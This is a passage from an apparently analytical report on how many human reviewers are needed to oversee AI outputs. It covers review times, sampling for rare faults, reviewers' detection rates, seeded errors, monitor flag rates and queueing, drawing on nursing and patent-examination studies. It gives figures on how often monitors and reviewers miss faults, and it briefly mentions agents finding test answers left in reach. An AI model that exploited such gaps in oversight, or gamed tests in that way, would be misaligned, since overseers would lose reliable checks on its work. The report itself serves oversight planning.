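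Expert grading of professional work takes far longer than moderation. *GDPval* (2025) tested AI models on realistic work tasks by having experts in each occupation rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work and justify their choices in detail. Each comparison took over an hour on average across 220 tasks. Checking one output takes less time, since each comparison covered at least two, but this figure is probably a better guide than moderation times to how long it takes to review a long technical report.

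Choosing between these figures affects the staffing estimate more than refining them does. Reviewing 10,000 outputs a week takes 56 reviewer-hours, or one and a half people, if each review takes 20 seconds, and 267 people if each takes an hour.

There is plenty of research on AI-written code, but it rarely shows how many minutes a review takes. Most of it covers pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that someone has to accept. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that review times for pull requests from OpenAI's Codex were ten times shorter, and questioned how deep those reviews were. Two studies from July 2026 also found that agents' pull requests got through review faster than people's, but their findings on comments differed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found more comments on agents' work, though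 the overall difference was negligible, while *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found fewer, even per line of code.

These are elapsed times, so they include waiting. A pull request may wait two days and then take four minutes to read, or go through immediately because nobody read it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents and found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them. Most of the rest had recorded reviews only from other agents. People took part in the recorded review of 16 per cent, although some may have read the code without leaving a comment.

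AI-written code may take people more work to review than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 respondents ranked eight review activities by the time they spent on each, with 1 taking the most time. Running the code to test it moved up from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written code to 4.91 for AI-written code, while writing feedback moved down. The ranks can't show whether the total time rose, but they suggest that a lab should not reuse a standard it measured on human-written code for reviews of AI-written code.

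A lab that reviews long agent sessions should time its own reviewers before it sets a budget, because the code studies and moderation figures don't show how many minutes a person needs to read one.

### The time people get and the time the work needs

The moderators' 20 seconds is a quota based on how fast employers wanted people to work, so a lab that adopted it would also adopt the employers' decision about quality. The London workers had to keep their accuracy above 90 per cent, and even a bathroom break lowered their performance scores. In India, Chatterjee, who led the study, saw moderators pick the items they could assess quickly and leave the complex ones. Some removed a post because that took two steps, while showing it to fewer people would have taken four.

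If reviewers finish the easy outputs and leave the rest in the queue, a timing study based on completed reviews will also underestimate the average review time for the whole queue. Simborg's complaint that timing nurses formalises existing practice applies even more strongly to AI oversight, because a short review often looks the same in the records as a thorough one.

The best evidence that less time makes for worse review is still Frakes and Wasserman's research on patent examiners. After promotion cut their hours per application, examiners searched less and granted weaker patents. Experience may have helped them work faster, but that alone should not have made their patents less valid.

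Promotion also changes things like an examiner's duties and ambitions, so the study doesn't fully isolate the effect of time. AI review also differs from patent examination, where an application may take many hours. But the study shows how a time standard can go wrong. If a patent office had timed its senior examiners, it would have recorded fewer hours per application and might have concluded that everyone could work at that pace.

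A lab can run the missing experiment itself by giving reviewers different amounts of time for similar outputs and finding the point beyond which extra time doesn't help them catch more errors. This requires a way to measure whether reviewers notice errors. Without one, the lab can record only how long its reviewers usually spend.

### Why reviews are harder to standardise

Nurses do the same tasks hundreds of times a week, and most nurses on a ward can do most of them. Reviews are less repetitive. Naito compares a patent application with three claims and a ten-page specification to one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. A lab's outputs may differ as much in length and also in subject, so someone who can check a chemistry report may be unable to check a change to a payment system.

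Long and short tasks average out across a ward, but they do so less when reviewers specialise. If review times vary as much as the times for changing a patient's position, the total time for 100 reviews has a relative spread of 12 per cent when any reviewer can take any of them. If only one specialist can handle 16 of those reviews, the total time for the 16 has a relative spread of 29 per cent.

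A change of model is worse, because it affects many reviews at once. If the new model writes longer reports, nearly every review takes longer, and the long reviews no longer cancel out against short ones. When any two review times have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

$$\text{relative spread of the total} = c\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

where *c* is again the standard deviation divided by the mean. With a correlation of only 0.1, the spread for 100 reviews rises from 12 to 39 per cent. More reviews hardly help, because the spread never falls below *c* multiplied by the square root of ρ, which is 37 per cent here.

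The average review time can also change when the mix of easy and difficult cases changes, even if each kind takes as long as before. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' pull requests tend either to go through immediately or to fail after repeated rounds of changes. Suppose 80 per cent of a lab's reviews take 2 minutes and the rest take 50. The average is 11.6 minutes, although no review takes close to that long. If a new model raises the share of difficult cases from 20 to 30 per cent, the average rises to 16.4 minutes, and the team needs 41 per cent more reviewer-hours for the same number of outputs.

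A defender of the nursing template can reply that much AI work is narrow and repetitive. A lender that uses AI to draft credit memos, for example, gets similar documents each time and can tell reviewers exactly what to check. For such workflows, *EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes that at least two practitioners grade each output against a fixed list of criteria, without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it, and that a third settle disagreements. If the graders' agreement, measured by kappa, is below 0.6, the organisation rewrites the criteria.

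That procedure standardises only the judgement, but reviewers have to agree on how to judge the work before their times can be compared. If one reviewer checks every figure in a memo and another reads only the conclusion, their times measure different tasks. Even the experts in *GDPval*, who worked within their own occupations, agreed on only 71 per cent of their rankings.

The reply is therefore right about narrow workflows, where a time standard can be about as dependable as a hospital's. Investigations of unusual agent sessions have little in common with one another, so a lab should plan for them with a range of minutes and revise it often.

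For outputs that differ mainly in size, the lab could base the standard on things software can count, such as pages, lines changed or tool calls. Naito proposes a score of this kind for the load a submission places on reviewers, but describes it as an unvalidated proxy. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort* offers some support, since it found that the size of a pull request tracked the number of reviews and comments it received better than earlier research had found size to track the time until acceptance. A lab can use its own timed reviews to decide how much weight to give each count.

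### Timing reviews again after a model change

When a lab introduces a new model, it can check its time standards as follows:

1. Write down what a complete review in the tier covers, and use the same description for the old and new models.
2. Draw random outputs from both models on similar tasks, mix them, and don't tell reviewers which model produced which. Otherwise a change in the reviewers could look like a change in the model.
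3. Assign the outputs instead of letting reviewers choose, set no quota, and record the time spent on reviews that nobody manages to finish.
4. Record triage, judging and response separately, so that a change in the total has an explanation.
5. Have a second person check that each review was complete, and add the extra minutes if the first reviewer has to go back to it.
6. Change the standard if the two averages differ by more than the margin of error.

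The number of reviews to time depends on how much they vary. *Development of a Machine Learning–Based Patient Classification System for a Gastroenterology Ward* uses the standard formula

$$n = \left(\frac{z\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the times, δ is the error the planner will accept and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Its observers timed each nursing activity seven times. With the standard deviation of 98.5 seconds that its pilot study found for infusions, seven timings give the average to within about 73 seconds. That may do for a long task but not for a short one.

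Suppose reviews in a tier average 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. Estimating one model's average to within 5 minutes takes 62 timed reviews. Estimating the difference between two models to within 5 minutes takes 123 reviews of each, because both averages are uncertain. Those 246 reviews take 82 reviewer-hours, or more than two weeks of one person's time, for a single tier. Timing reviews the lab would have done anyway adds less work. A lab with many tiers should start with those that use the most reviewer-hours.

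Until the new times are ready, the lab can keep the old standard and add a margin. It should time the reviews again after a month or two, because reviewers are slower while they are learning what kinds of mistakes the new model makes.

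## Deciding how many outputs to review

Nursing has no formula for the review rate because hospitals nurse every patient. For random checks and investigations, a lab can work backwards from a goal, such as a good chance of seeing a rare fault or a minimum share of correct outputs. The review rate needed to meet that goal depends on the detection rate, the share of real errors in reviewed outputs that the reviewer notices.

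### Seeing a rare fault at least once

Suppose that a share *p* of outputs have a certain fault, and reviewers read *n* outputs chosen at random. The chance that none of them has the fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be confident of seeing at least one example, the lab needs this chance to be no more than 1 − *c*, where *c* is the confidence it wants, such as 0.95. Solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

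For rare faults at 95 per cent confidence, *n* is approximately 3 divided by *p*. If the fault occurs in one output in 10,000, *n* is about 30,000. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take about 10,000 reviewer-hours, or a year of full-time work for five people who take no leave.

The formula assumes that reviewers notice every fault in the outputs they review. If they notice only a share *d*, the chance that one review reveals a fault falls from *p* to *pd*, and the lab needs about 1/*d* times as many reviews. For example, if reviewers notice 60 per cent of faults, a lab that would otherwise need 30,000 reviews needs 50,000.

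| Fault rate | Reviews if reviewers notice every fault | Reviews if they notice 60 per cent | Reviewer-hours at 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 99 | 33 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 498 | 166 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,992 | 1,664 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 49,928 | 16,643 |

(All rows use 95 per cent confidence, and the hours assume 20 minutes per review.)

Several recent proposals for auditing AI rely on the same arithmetic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that outside auditors question a lab's staff about work done with AI, to find out whether anyone understands it. If 5 per cent of the work would fail an audit, the auditors need 45 audits for a 90 per cent chance of seeing a failure and 90 for a 99 per cent chance. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, also gives a figure of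 90.

The formula also limits what a lab can conclude when reviewers find no faults. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran an AI agent repeatedly on office tasks and counted the runs that did damage. When a task had no damaging runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its damage rate reached 36.9 per cent after eight runs and 20.6 per cent after 16. Similarly, 300 clean reviews are good evidence that a fault affects fewer than one output in 100, but almost no evidence about a fault that affects one in 10,000.

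Estimating how common a fault is takes more reviews than finding it once. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculate that about 200 reviews are enough to estimate a rate below 10 per cent to within five percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a bad tier from a good one, but not a rate of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent.

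### Random checks and flagged outputs

The sample size hardly depends on how much the lab produces. Suppose that one output in 10,000 is faulty. A lab with 100,000 outputs a week has to review about 26,000 of them to be 95 per cent sure of including a faulty one. A lab with 10 million needs about 29,900, so producing a hundred times as much adds only 15 per cent to the work. (The smaller lab needs slightly fewer because its sample covers a quarter of everything it produced.)

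Unlike random checks, investigating flagged outputs takes more work as a lab's output grows. If a monitor flags one output in 1,000 and people spend 20 minutes on every flag, the smaller lab needs 33 reviewer-hours a week and the larger one needs 3,333, or about 89 people. A lab that expects its output to grow should therefore worry more about the size of its investigation team than about random checks.

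Random checks have to start again when the lab changes its model, because 30,000 reviews of the old model's outputs are weak evidence about the new one's. A lab that replaces its model every three months would need about 20 people reading full-time to look for one-in-10,000 faults, even if they noticed every fault. Most labs would do better to use random checks for faults that affect about one output in 100, and to rely on monitors for rarer ones. *Comprehension Audits* similarly concludes that auditors need warning signs to guide them when failures are rare, but should still choose some audits at random to follow trends.

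Relying on monitors has its own cost, because a fault now has to get past two checks before anyone acts on it. The share of all faults that investigation finds is

$$\text{share found} = s \times r \times d$$

where *s* is the share of faulty outputs that the monitor flags, *r* is the share of flags that people read and *d* is the detection rate. With *s* at 70 per cent, *d* at 60 per cent and every flag read, people find 42 per cent of the faults. Hiring more reviewers can't raise that figure, since they already read every flag.

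The value of *s* varies widely. Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners that read agents' transcripts and look for flaws in the tests the agents were taking, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. A single scanner caught between 17 and 93 per cent of the flaws that human graders confirmed, depending on the kind of flaw and the model the scanner used. These figures may be too high, because the graders could see the scanners' verdicts.

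To measure *s*, people have to read some outputs that the monitor did not flag. Mohl and colleagues aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test, then weighted each one by the number of transcripts it represented. If people read 25 of 500 unflagged transcripts and find one flaw, that flaw counts as 20. This takes far less reading than a simple random sample, which would contain very few flaws. But the estimates are rough, because finding one more or one fewer flaw in the unflagged group changes them a lot.

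### Dividing the hours among tiers

A lab with a fixed number of hours for random checks has to divide them among its review tiers. If the aim is the most precise estimate of how many outputs are faulty overall, the standard solution is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who developed it in 1934. In a version that allows for different review times, the number of reviews in tier *i* is

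$$n_i = 60H \times \frac{V_i\, s_i / \sqrt{m_i}}{\sum_j V_j\, s_j \sqrt{m_j}}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

where *H* is the reviewer-hours available, *V* is the number of outputs in a tier, *m* is the minutes per review, *p* is the tier's fault rate and *s* now stands for the standard deviation within the tier. A tier gets more reviews if it is large, if its fault rate is higher (up to one half) or if its reviews are quick.

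The lab from the discussion of tiers has 980,000 outputs in its lowest tier, of which one in 1,000 is faulty, and 20,000 in higher tiers, of which one in 50 is faulty. If a review takes 5 minutes in the lowest tier and 20 minutes in the others, and the lab has 400 reviewer-hours, Neyman allocation gives the lowest tier about 4,065 reviews and 85 per cent of the hours. The higher tiers get about 184 reviews.

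Under this plan, reviewers who noticed every fault would find about eight. They would find 24 if they spent all 400 hours on the higher tiers, which hold the riskier outputs, but the lab would then learn nothing about the lowest tier, where most of its faulty outputs are. Neyman allocation therefore suits random checks but not investigation. To find as many faults as possible, a lab should send reviewers wherever they find the most faults per hour, a rate given by 60*pd*/*m*.

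Neyman allocation also treats every fault as equally bad. A lab can correct this by multiplying each tier's *s* by the harm a typical fault in that tier does. If a fault in the higher tiers counts as 50 times as harmful as one in the lowest, the higher tiers' share of the hours rises from 15 to 90 per cent. The choice of harm weight therefore affects the result much more than the statistical refinement does.

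Another weakness is that the lab has to know the fault rates before it has measured them. It can start with a guess and update it, but a tier in which reviewers have found no faults would have an *s* of zero and get no more reviews. Each tier therefore needs a minimum number of reviews. About 300 would be reasonable, because if reviewers are thorough, finding no faults in that many reviews rules out a fault rate above 1 per cent.

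### Working back from a reliability target

A company that uses AI for routine work may care less about seeing a rare fault than about how often the final result is right. It can set a target for that and find the lowest review rate that meets it. If the company accepts some outputs unread and sends the rest to people, the share that ends up right is

$$R = (1-r)\,a + r\,h$$

where *r* is the review rate, *a* is the share of unread outputs that are right and *h* is the share of reviewed outputs that are right once the reviewer has finished with them.

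*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, applied this method to 16 AI agent systems. Each system worked through 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each audit, the system gave a verdict and a percentage confidence. The study treated verdicts below a confidence threshold as if they went to a human reviewer. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases, then tested it on the other half.

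Without human review, two of the systems were almost equally accurate, with GPT-5.4 giving the right verdict in 72.8 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. But to reach 76 per cent accuracy, people had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's verdicts and only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's. For 10,000 audits a week at 20 minutes per review, GPT-5.4 would need about 35 reviewers and Sonnet 5 about 26.

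The difference comes mainly from how well each system's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. For a randomly chosen right verdict and a randomly chosen wrong one, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Neither result is impressive, but using either system's confidence to choose outputs reduces the number that need review. The researchers chose thresholds that reached 81 per cent on the first half of the cases, to leave a margin for bad luck on the second. If the company had picked outputs at random, it would have needed to review nearly half of them to reach 81 per cent with either system.

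The exact percentages call for some caution because many systems use only a few round numbers for their confidence, so the threshold can move only in large steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five different values and could meet the target only if people reviewed everything. Qwen 3.7 Plus needed 61.9 per cent review and MiniMax M3 33.9 per cent, although they were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave 87.4 per cent reliability, far above the target. Sonnet 5 also overshot the target, at 85.6 per cent. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

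A bigger problem is that no human reviewed anything in the study. The researchers assumed that 90 per cent of reviewed cases would end up right, and then repeated the analysis with other values:

| Assumed share of reviewed cases that end up right | Review rate for GPT-5.4 | Review rate for Sonnet 5 | Average over all systems and targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% | 65.1% |
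| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% | 38.9% |

With GPT-5.4 and 10,000 audits a week, the company would need 24 reviewers if they were always right and 61 if they were right 80 per cent of the time. The skill of the reviewers matters more here than the choice between the two systems. It also limits the targets a company can set. When reviewers were right 80 per cent of the time, the highest target any system reached without sending every case to a person was 77.5 per cent.

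The review rate also depends on how "right" is defined. When the researchers required the system to have followed a proper procedure as well, the average rate rose from 53.0 to 69.8 per cent. Their method counts every failure equally unless the company adds a separate limit on severe losses.

If half of the outputs reviewers receive are already right, and reviewers never spoil a good one, they have to notice and correct 80 per cent of the faulty ones for 90 per cent to be right after review, as assumed. The available experiments suggest that this is optimistic.

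### How many faults people notice

The most relevant experiment is in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), where 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

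Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A lab therefore can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but often the extra work could not have exposed the defect. Some, for example, reran the example they had been given. In one task, the code for a billing system ignored refunds. Testing a cancelled charge would not have revealed this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have shown a nonzero balance where it should have been zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they looked at it without realising what it meant.

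The detection rate ranged from 8 per cent for the hardest defect to 75 per cent for the easiest, and from 17 per cent among beginners to 57 per cent among advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a lab should probably choose reviewers for their knowledge of the subject. People who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8 minutes. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped those who missed it, because fixing a defect also takes time.

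Professional reviewers might do better than these participants, most of whom rated themselves as intermediate programmers and some of whom felt that little was at stake. But the experiment was too easy in one respect, because one task in three had a silent defect, whereas a reviewer in a lab may read hundreds of sound outputs between faulty ones.

Psychologists have studied that situation for two decades, mostly with people who search pictures for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. Targets appear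 in well under 1 per cent of cancer screenings and baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

Reading an agent's transcript differs from searching an X-ray, and nobody seems to have measured the effect for AI review. If the effect carries over, better models make review harder because faults become rarer and reviewers detect a smaller share of them. Suppose a new model cuts the fault rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and the detection rate falls from 60 to 30 per cent as a result. The number of reviews needed to see one fault then rises from 5,000 to 100,000, a twentyfold increase, compared with tenfold if the detection rate had stayed the same.

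There is no easy remedy for missing rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed the misses to lapses of attention, so shorter shifts or more varied work might help. But Wolfe's group tried seven changes, including slower searching and working in pairs, and only short bursts with many targets, in which people learned whether they had been right, reduced misses. These bursts also led people to report more targets that weren't there. Rewards can also help, though in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* a target's frequency affected performance more than the reward for finding it.

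Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it, lowers the detection rate further. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said that both sets of tests had passed, so "I assumed the solution was correct". Others asked the agent to check its own work. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that someone who reads a machine's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer an independent check on it. A lab could hide the monitor's explanation until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement, but long transcripts would then take longer to review, because the explanation also shows the reviewer where to look.

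*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors from its outputs alone. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed agent runs and found that the typical error entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents seldom acted on it. A reviewer who reads the whole transcript has a chance to notice that evidence.

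Reading the full transcript takes longer than checking the final output, so a lab has to weigh the depth of each review against the number of reviews. The hours needed to find one fault are proportional to *m*/*d*, the minutes per review divided by the detection rate. If a full reading takes 20 minutes and reveals 60 per cent of faults, a 5-minute look at the final output is a better use of time as long as it reveals more than 15 per cent. But a quick look cannot reveal a fault that leaves no trace in the final output, however many outputs the lab samples, so at least some random checks should cover the full transcript.

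If two reviewers each notice 60 per cent of the faults in an output, together they would notice 84 per cent if their misses were unrelated. In practice they would notice fewer, because some faults are hard for everyone to spot. For random checks, the second reviewer would find more faults by reading a different output. A second opinion may be worthwhile before approving a payment or a deletion, because the action can't be undone if a fault is missed.

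### Measuring the detection rate with seeded errors

A lab can measure its reviewers' detection rate by placing known faults, called seeded errors, among the items for review and counting how many the reviewers report. It can't take the rate from a study of Python tasks, and natural faults are too rare to measure it with. Mohl and colleagues estimate that a useful measurement takes about 100 confirmed faults. If one output in 10,000 is faulty, a lab would have to examine about a million outputs to find that many.

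If reviewers notice 60 of 100 seeded errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 50 to 70 per cent. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take about 33 reviewer-hours. The lab can then use the detection rate to correct its other figures. For example, if the same reviewers found 12 real faults in a random sample, the sample probably contained about 20 (12 / 0.6).

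The measured detection rate depends heavily on which errors the lab plants. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the rate was 75 per cent for the easiest defect and 8 per cent for the hardest. Faults invented for a test are likely to be fairly easy to detect, because people can only plant faults they think of. Past incidents are a better source, but they include only faults that somebody noticed. It helps to plant several kinds of fault and report a rate for each, though each kind needs its own hundred or so examples.

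To expose the problem, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of an AI system's own faults that reviewers miss by the share of independently seeded faults that they miss. A ratio of 1 means that the seeded faults are a fair test. Suppose reviewers miss 20 per cent of seeded faults, but are later found to have missed 50 per cent of the known real ones. The ratio is then 2.5, and the lab needs about 60,000 reviews to see a one-in-10,000 fault, instead of the 37,000 it had planned. The ratio is hard to calculate early on because missed faults take time to surface, and some never do.

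Seeding also changes how people work. After participants in the coding study saw the results of their first three tasks, they fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent. One said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may explain part of the improvement. But if reviewers are more alert when they expect planted errors, an annual test will overstate how well they perform during the rest of the year. The lab should seed a small share of items all the time, so that it measures reviewers under their normal working conditions.

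Permanent seeding might even improve detection by making faults less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explores a similar idea for visual search, but describes the effect as particularly stubborn. Any benefit could also fade quickly. In the coding study, participants fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is a hint at most. If the lab tells reviewers how they did on seeded errors, it should also count their false alarms, since each one takes time away from reviewing other outputs.

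A planted fault must never reach a customer or a live system, so the lab has to keep a list of planted items and withdraw each one after review. In an approval queue, a planted action must do nothing if someone approves it. The people who write the planted items should not review them, and reviewers should not be able to recognise these items by their style or date.

A lab planning its random checks should use the detection rate for the kind of fault it most wants to find, which may be far below the average. If reviewers catch 75 per cent of such faults, finding one that occurs once in 10,000 outputs takes about 40,000 reviews. If they catch only 8 per cent, it takes about 374,000 reviews, or 125,000 reviewer-hours. A lab is unlikely to pay for that, and would do better to build an automatic test for that kind of fault.

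## Staffing for peaks, waiting times and growth

Review tiers, time standards and review rates together give an average number of reviewer-hours per week. As on any hospital ward, hiring exactly enough people for that average will leave a lab short of reviewers in busy weeks, and the spare hours in quiet weeks will not make up for the shortage.

### Staffing wards to the average

*Costs and consequences of using average demand to plan baseline nurse staffing* (Saville, Monks and colleagues, 2020) simulated a year on 81 English wards. For each six-hour shift, the model drew the number of patients and their classes from the ward's records and removed a few nurses for short-notice sickness. It then filled any gap where possible, first with spare nurses from related wards and then with temporary staff. The chance of getting temporary staff at short notice was between 5 and 45 per cent, depending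 on the time of day and the type of staff.

The researchers compared three levels of permanent staffing, all based on 20 days of data from the Safer Nursing Care Tool. The standard level met the average need, and the low level was 80 per cent of that. The high level met the 90th percentile of need, which is enough for nine days in ten.

| Permanent staffing | Hours per patient day | Patient shifts over 15% short of staff | Patient shifts over 15% above need | Hours worked by temporary staff |
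|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.4 | 65% | under 1% | 16% |
| Standard | 6.7 | 32% | 4% | 7% |
| High | 7.3 | 21% | just under 10% | 5% |

The 28-patient example ward averages 7.6 people on duty, so a 15 per cent shortage leaves it short by more than one person. With average staffing, nearly a third of patients were on wards this short of staff on any given shift, even after the hospital had looked for replacements.

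Shortages were eight times as common as surpluses at the standard level. One reason is that sickness can only reduce the number of nurses. The model also treated temporary and redeployed nurses as 10 to 25 per cent less productive, so replacing an absent nurse one for one still left a gap. The same factors probably explain why the high level fell short for 21 per cent of patient shifts, although in theory it should have covered nine days in ten.

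Moving nurses between wards hardly helped. Redeployed staff worked less than 1 per cent of all hours, because a ward seldom had nurses to spare when a related ward needed them. The low staffing level did save money, but Saville and colleagues attribute the saving to unfilled shifts.

These figures come from a model that assumes the tool's estimate of need is correct, so they show how often a ward falls below its target, not how often patients are harmed. They also depend on the fact that a patient who needs help can't wait for a quieter day, whereas a flagged transcript often can. A lab therefore has to know how long its outputs will wait for review and what it costs to shorten the wait.

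### How a queue forms

The mathematics of queues began with telephone exchanges, when the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out how many lines and operators an exchange needed. The starting point is the offered load, which is the number of reviewers who would be busy on average if no output ever had to wait:

$$R = \frac{\lambda m}{60}$$

where *λ* is the number of outputs that arrive for review in an hour and *m* is the minutes per review. If 30 outputs arrive each hour and a review takes 20 minutes, the load is 10. It is the basic equation again, expressed per hour instead of per week.

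Utilisation is the share of their time that reviewers on duty spend reviewing, calculated as the load divided by the number of reviewers. With ten reviewers for a load of 10, utilisation is 100 per cent, and the queue eventually grows without limit. The team has exactly enough time for the work, but some reviewers sit idle when outputs arrive slowly, and they cannot recover that time when the next burst arrives.

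Queues grow long well before utilisation reaches 100 per cent. For a single reviewer and outputs that arrive at random, the average wait is

$$\text{wait} = m \times \frac{u}{1-u} \times \frac{1+c^2}{2}$$

where *u* is the utilisation and *c* is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their mean. If reviews average 20 minutes and *c* is 1, the average wait is 20 minutes at 50 per cent utilisation, 80 minutes at 80 per cent and more than six hours at 95 per cent. A manager who sees a reviewer idle for a fifth of the day may think that there is room for more work, but filling most of that time would make every output wait far longer.

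The last term reflects how much uneven review times lengthen the wait. In the earlier example, where 80 per cent of reviews take 2 minutes and the rest take 50, the average review takes 11.6 minutes and *c* is about 1.66. At 80 per cent utilisation, the average wait is 87 minutes. If every review took exactly 11.6 minutes, the wait would be 23 minutes for the same total work. Much of the difference comes from two-minute reviews waiting behind fifty-minute ones, so a lab could shorten the average wait by giving long sessions their own queue or by letting short reviews go first.

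### The square-root rule

A larger team needs proportionally less slack. When outputs arrive independently, the number that reviewers are working on at once typically varies by about the square root of its average. A load of 10 therefore goes up and down by about 3, or a third, while a load of 1,000 varies by about 32, or 3 per cent. This leads to a rule for the number of reviewers on duty:

$$N = R + \beta\sqrt{R}$$

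The margin factor *β* sets the quality of service. Halfin and Whitt proved in 1981 that, for large teams, the chance that an output has to wait depends only on this factor:

$$P(\text{wait}) \approx \frac{1}{1 + \beta\,\Phi(\beta)/\varphi(\beta)}$$

where Φ(*β*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *β*, and φ(*β*) is the height of the bell curve at that point. With a margin factor of 0.5, about half of all outputs wait. With a factor of 1 the share is 22 per cent, and with a factor of 2 it is under 3 per cent.

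The table below uses a margin factor of 1 and 20-minute reviews. Its waiting probabilities come from Erlang's exact formula, which gives slightly higher values for small teams.

| Offered load | Reviewers on duty | Utilisation | Outputs that wait | Average wait, if any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 33% | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 13 | 77% | 29% | 7 minutes |
| 100 | 110 | 91% | 24% | 2 minutes |
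| 1,000 | 1,032 | 97% | 22% | 38 seconds |

A lab with a load of 10 needs 30 per cent more reviewers than its load, while a lab with a load of 1,000 needs about 3 per cent more. With a margin of only 3 per cent, the smaller lab would have 11 reviewers on duty after rounding up, and 68 per cent of its outputs would wait for a reviewer. A 30 per cent margin would give the larger lab nearly 270 more reviewers than it needed.

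These figures cover only reviewers on duty, so a lab still has to add the uplift for leave and sickness, as well as time for breaks and meetings. With an uplift of 22 per cent and a 37.5-hour working week, a lab needs to employ about 16 people to have 13 reviewers on duty, before any allowance for meetings.

The right margin also depends on the kind of review. An agent that needs approval stops until somebody answers, so a wait of even a few minutes may matter. An investigation can often wait a few hours. With 11 reviewers for a load of 10, the outputs that have to wait are delayed by 20 minutes on average, which would be acceptable for investigations. Random checks can wait longest, so reviewers can do them whenever the approval queue is empty. The lab should still draw the sample on a fixed schedule, because if reviewers skip random checks on busy days, the sample will contain few outputs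 from those days.

Specialisation undoes much of the saving from size. A hundred separate teams with a load of 10 each need about 1,300 reviewers in total, compared with 1,032 if every reviewer could handle every subject. Training some reviewers in a second subject would remove part of the difference.

### Why one ratio can't suit every ward

In *Nurse Staffing in Medical Units* (2011), de Véricourt and Jennings use the same mathematics to argue against fixed nurse-to-patient ratios. They model a ward as a queue with a fixed number of patients. Each patient is stable for a while, then needs a nurse, and waits if all the nurses are busy. They conclude that a fixed ratio can't provide consistently good service on wards of different sizes, and that small wards should have more nurses per patient than large ones.

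A simplified version shows why. Assume that each patient needs a nurse 15 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and that the hospital provides one nurse for every five patients, as California requires on ordinary wards. On a ward with ten patients and two nurses, more patients than nurses need attention at once about 18 per cent of the time. On a ward with 60 patients and 12 nurses, this happens about 11 per cent of the time. The nurses are equally busy on average, but patients on the small ward are more likely to wait. (The real difference depends on how long the patients then occupy the nurses.)

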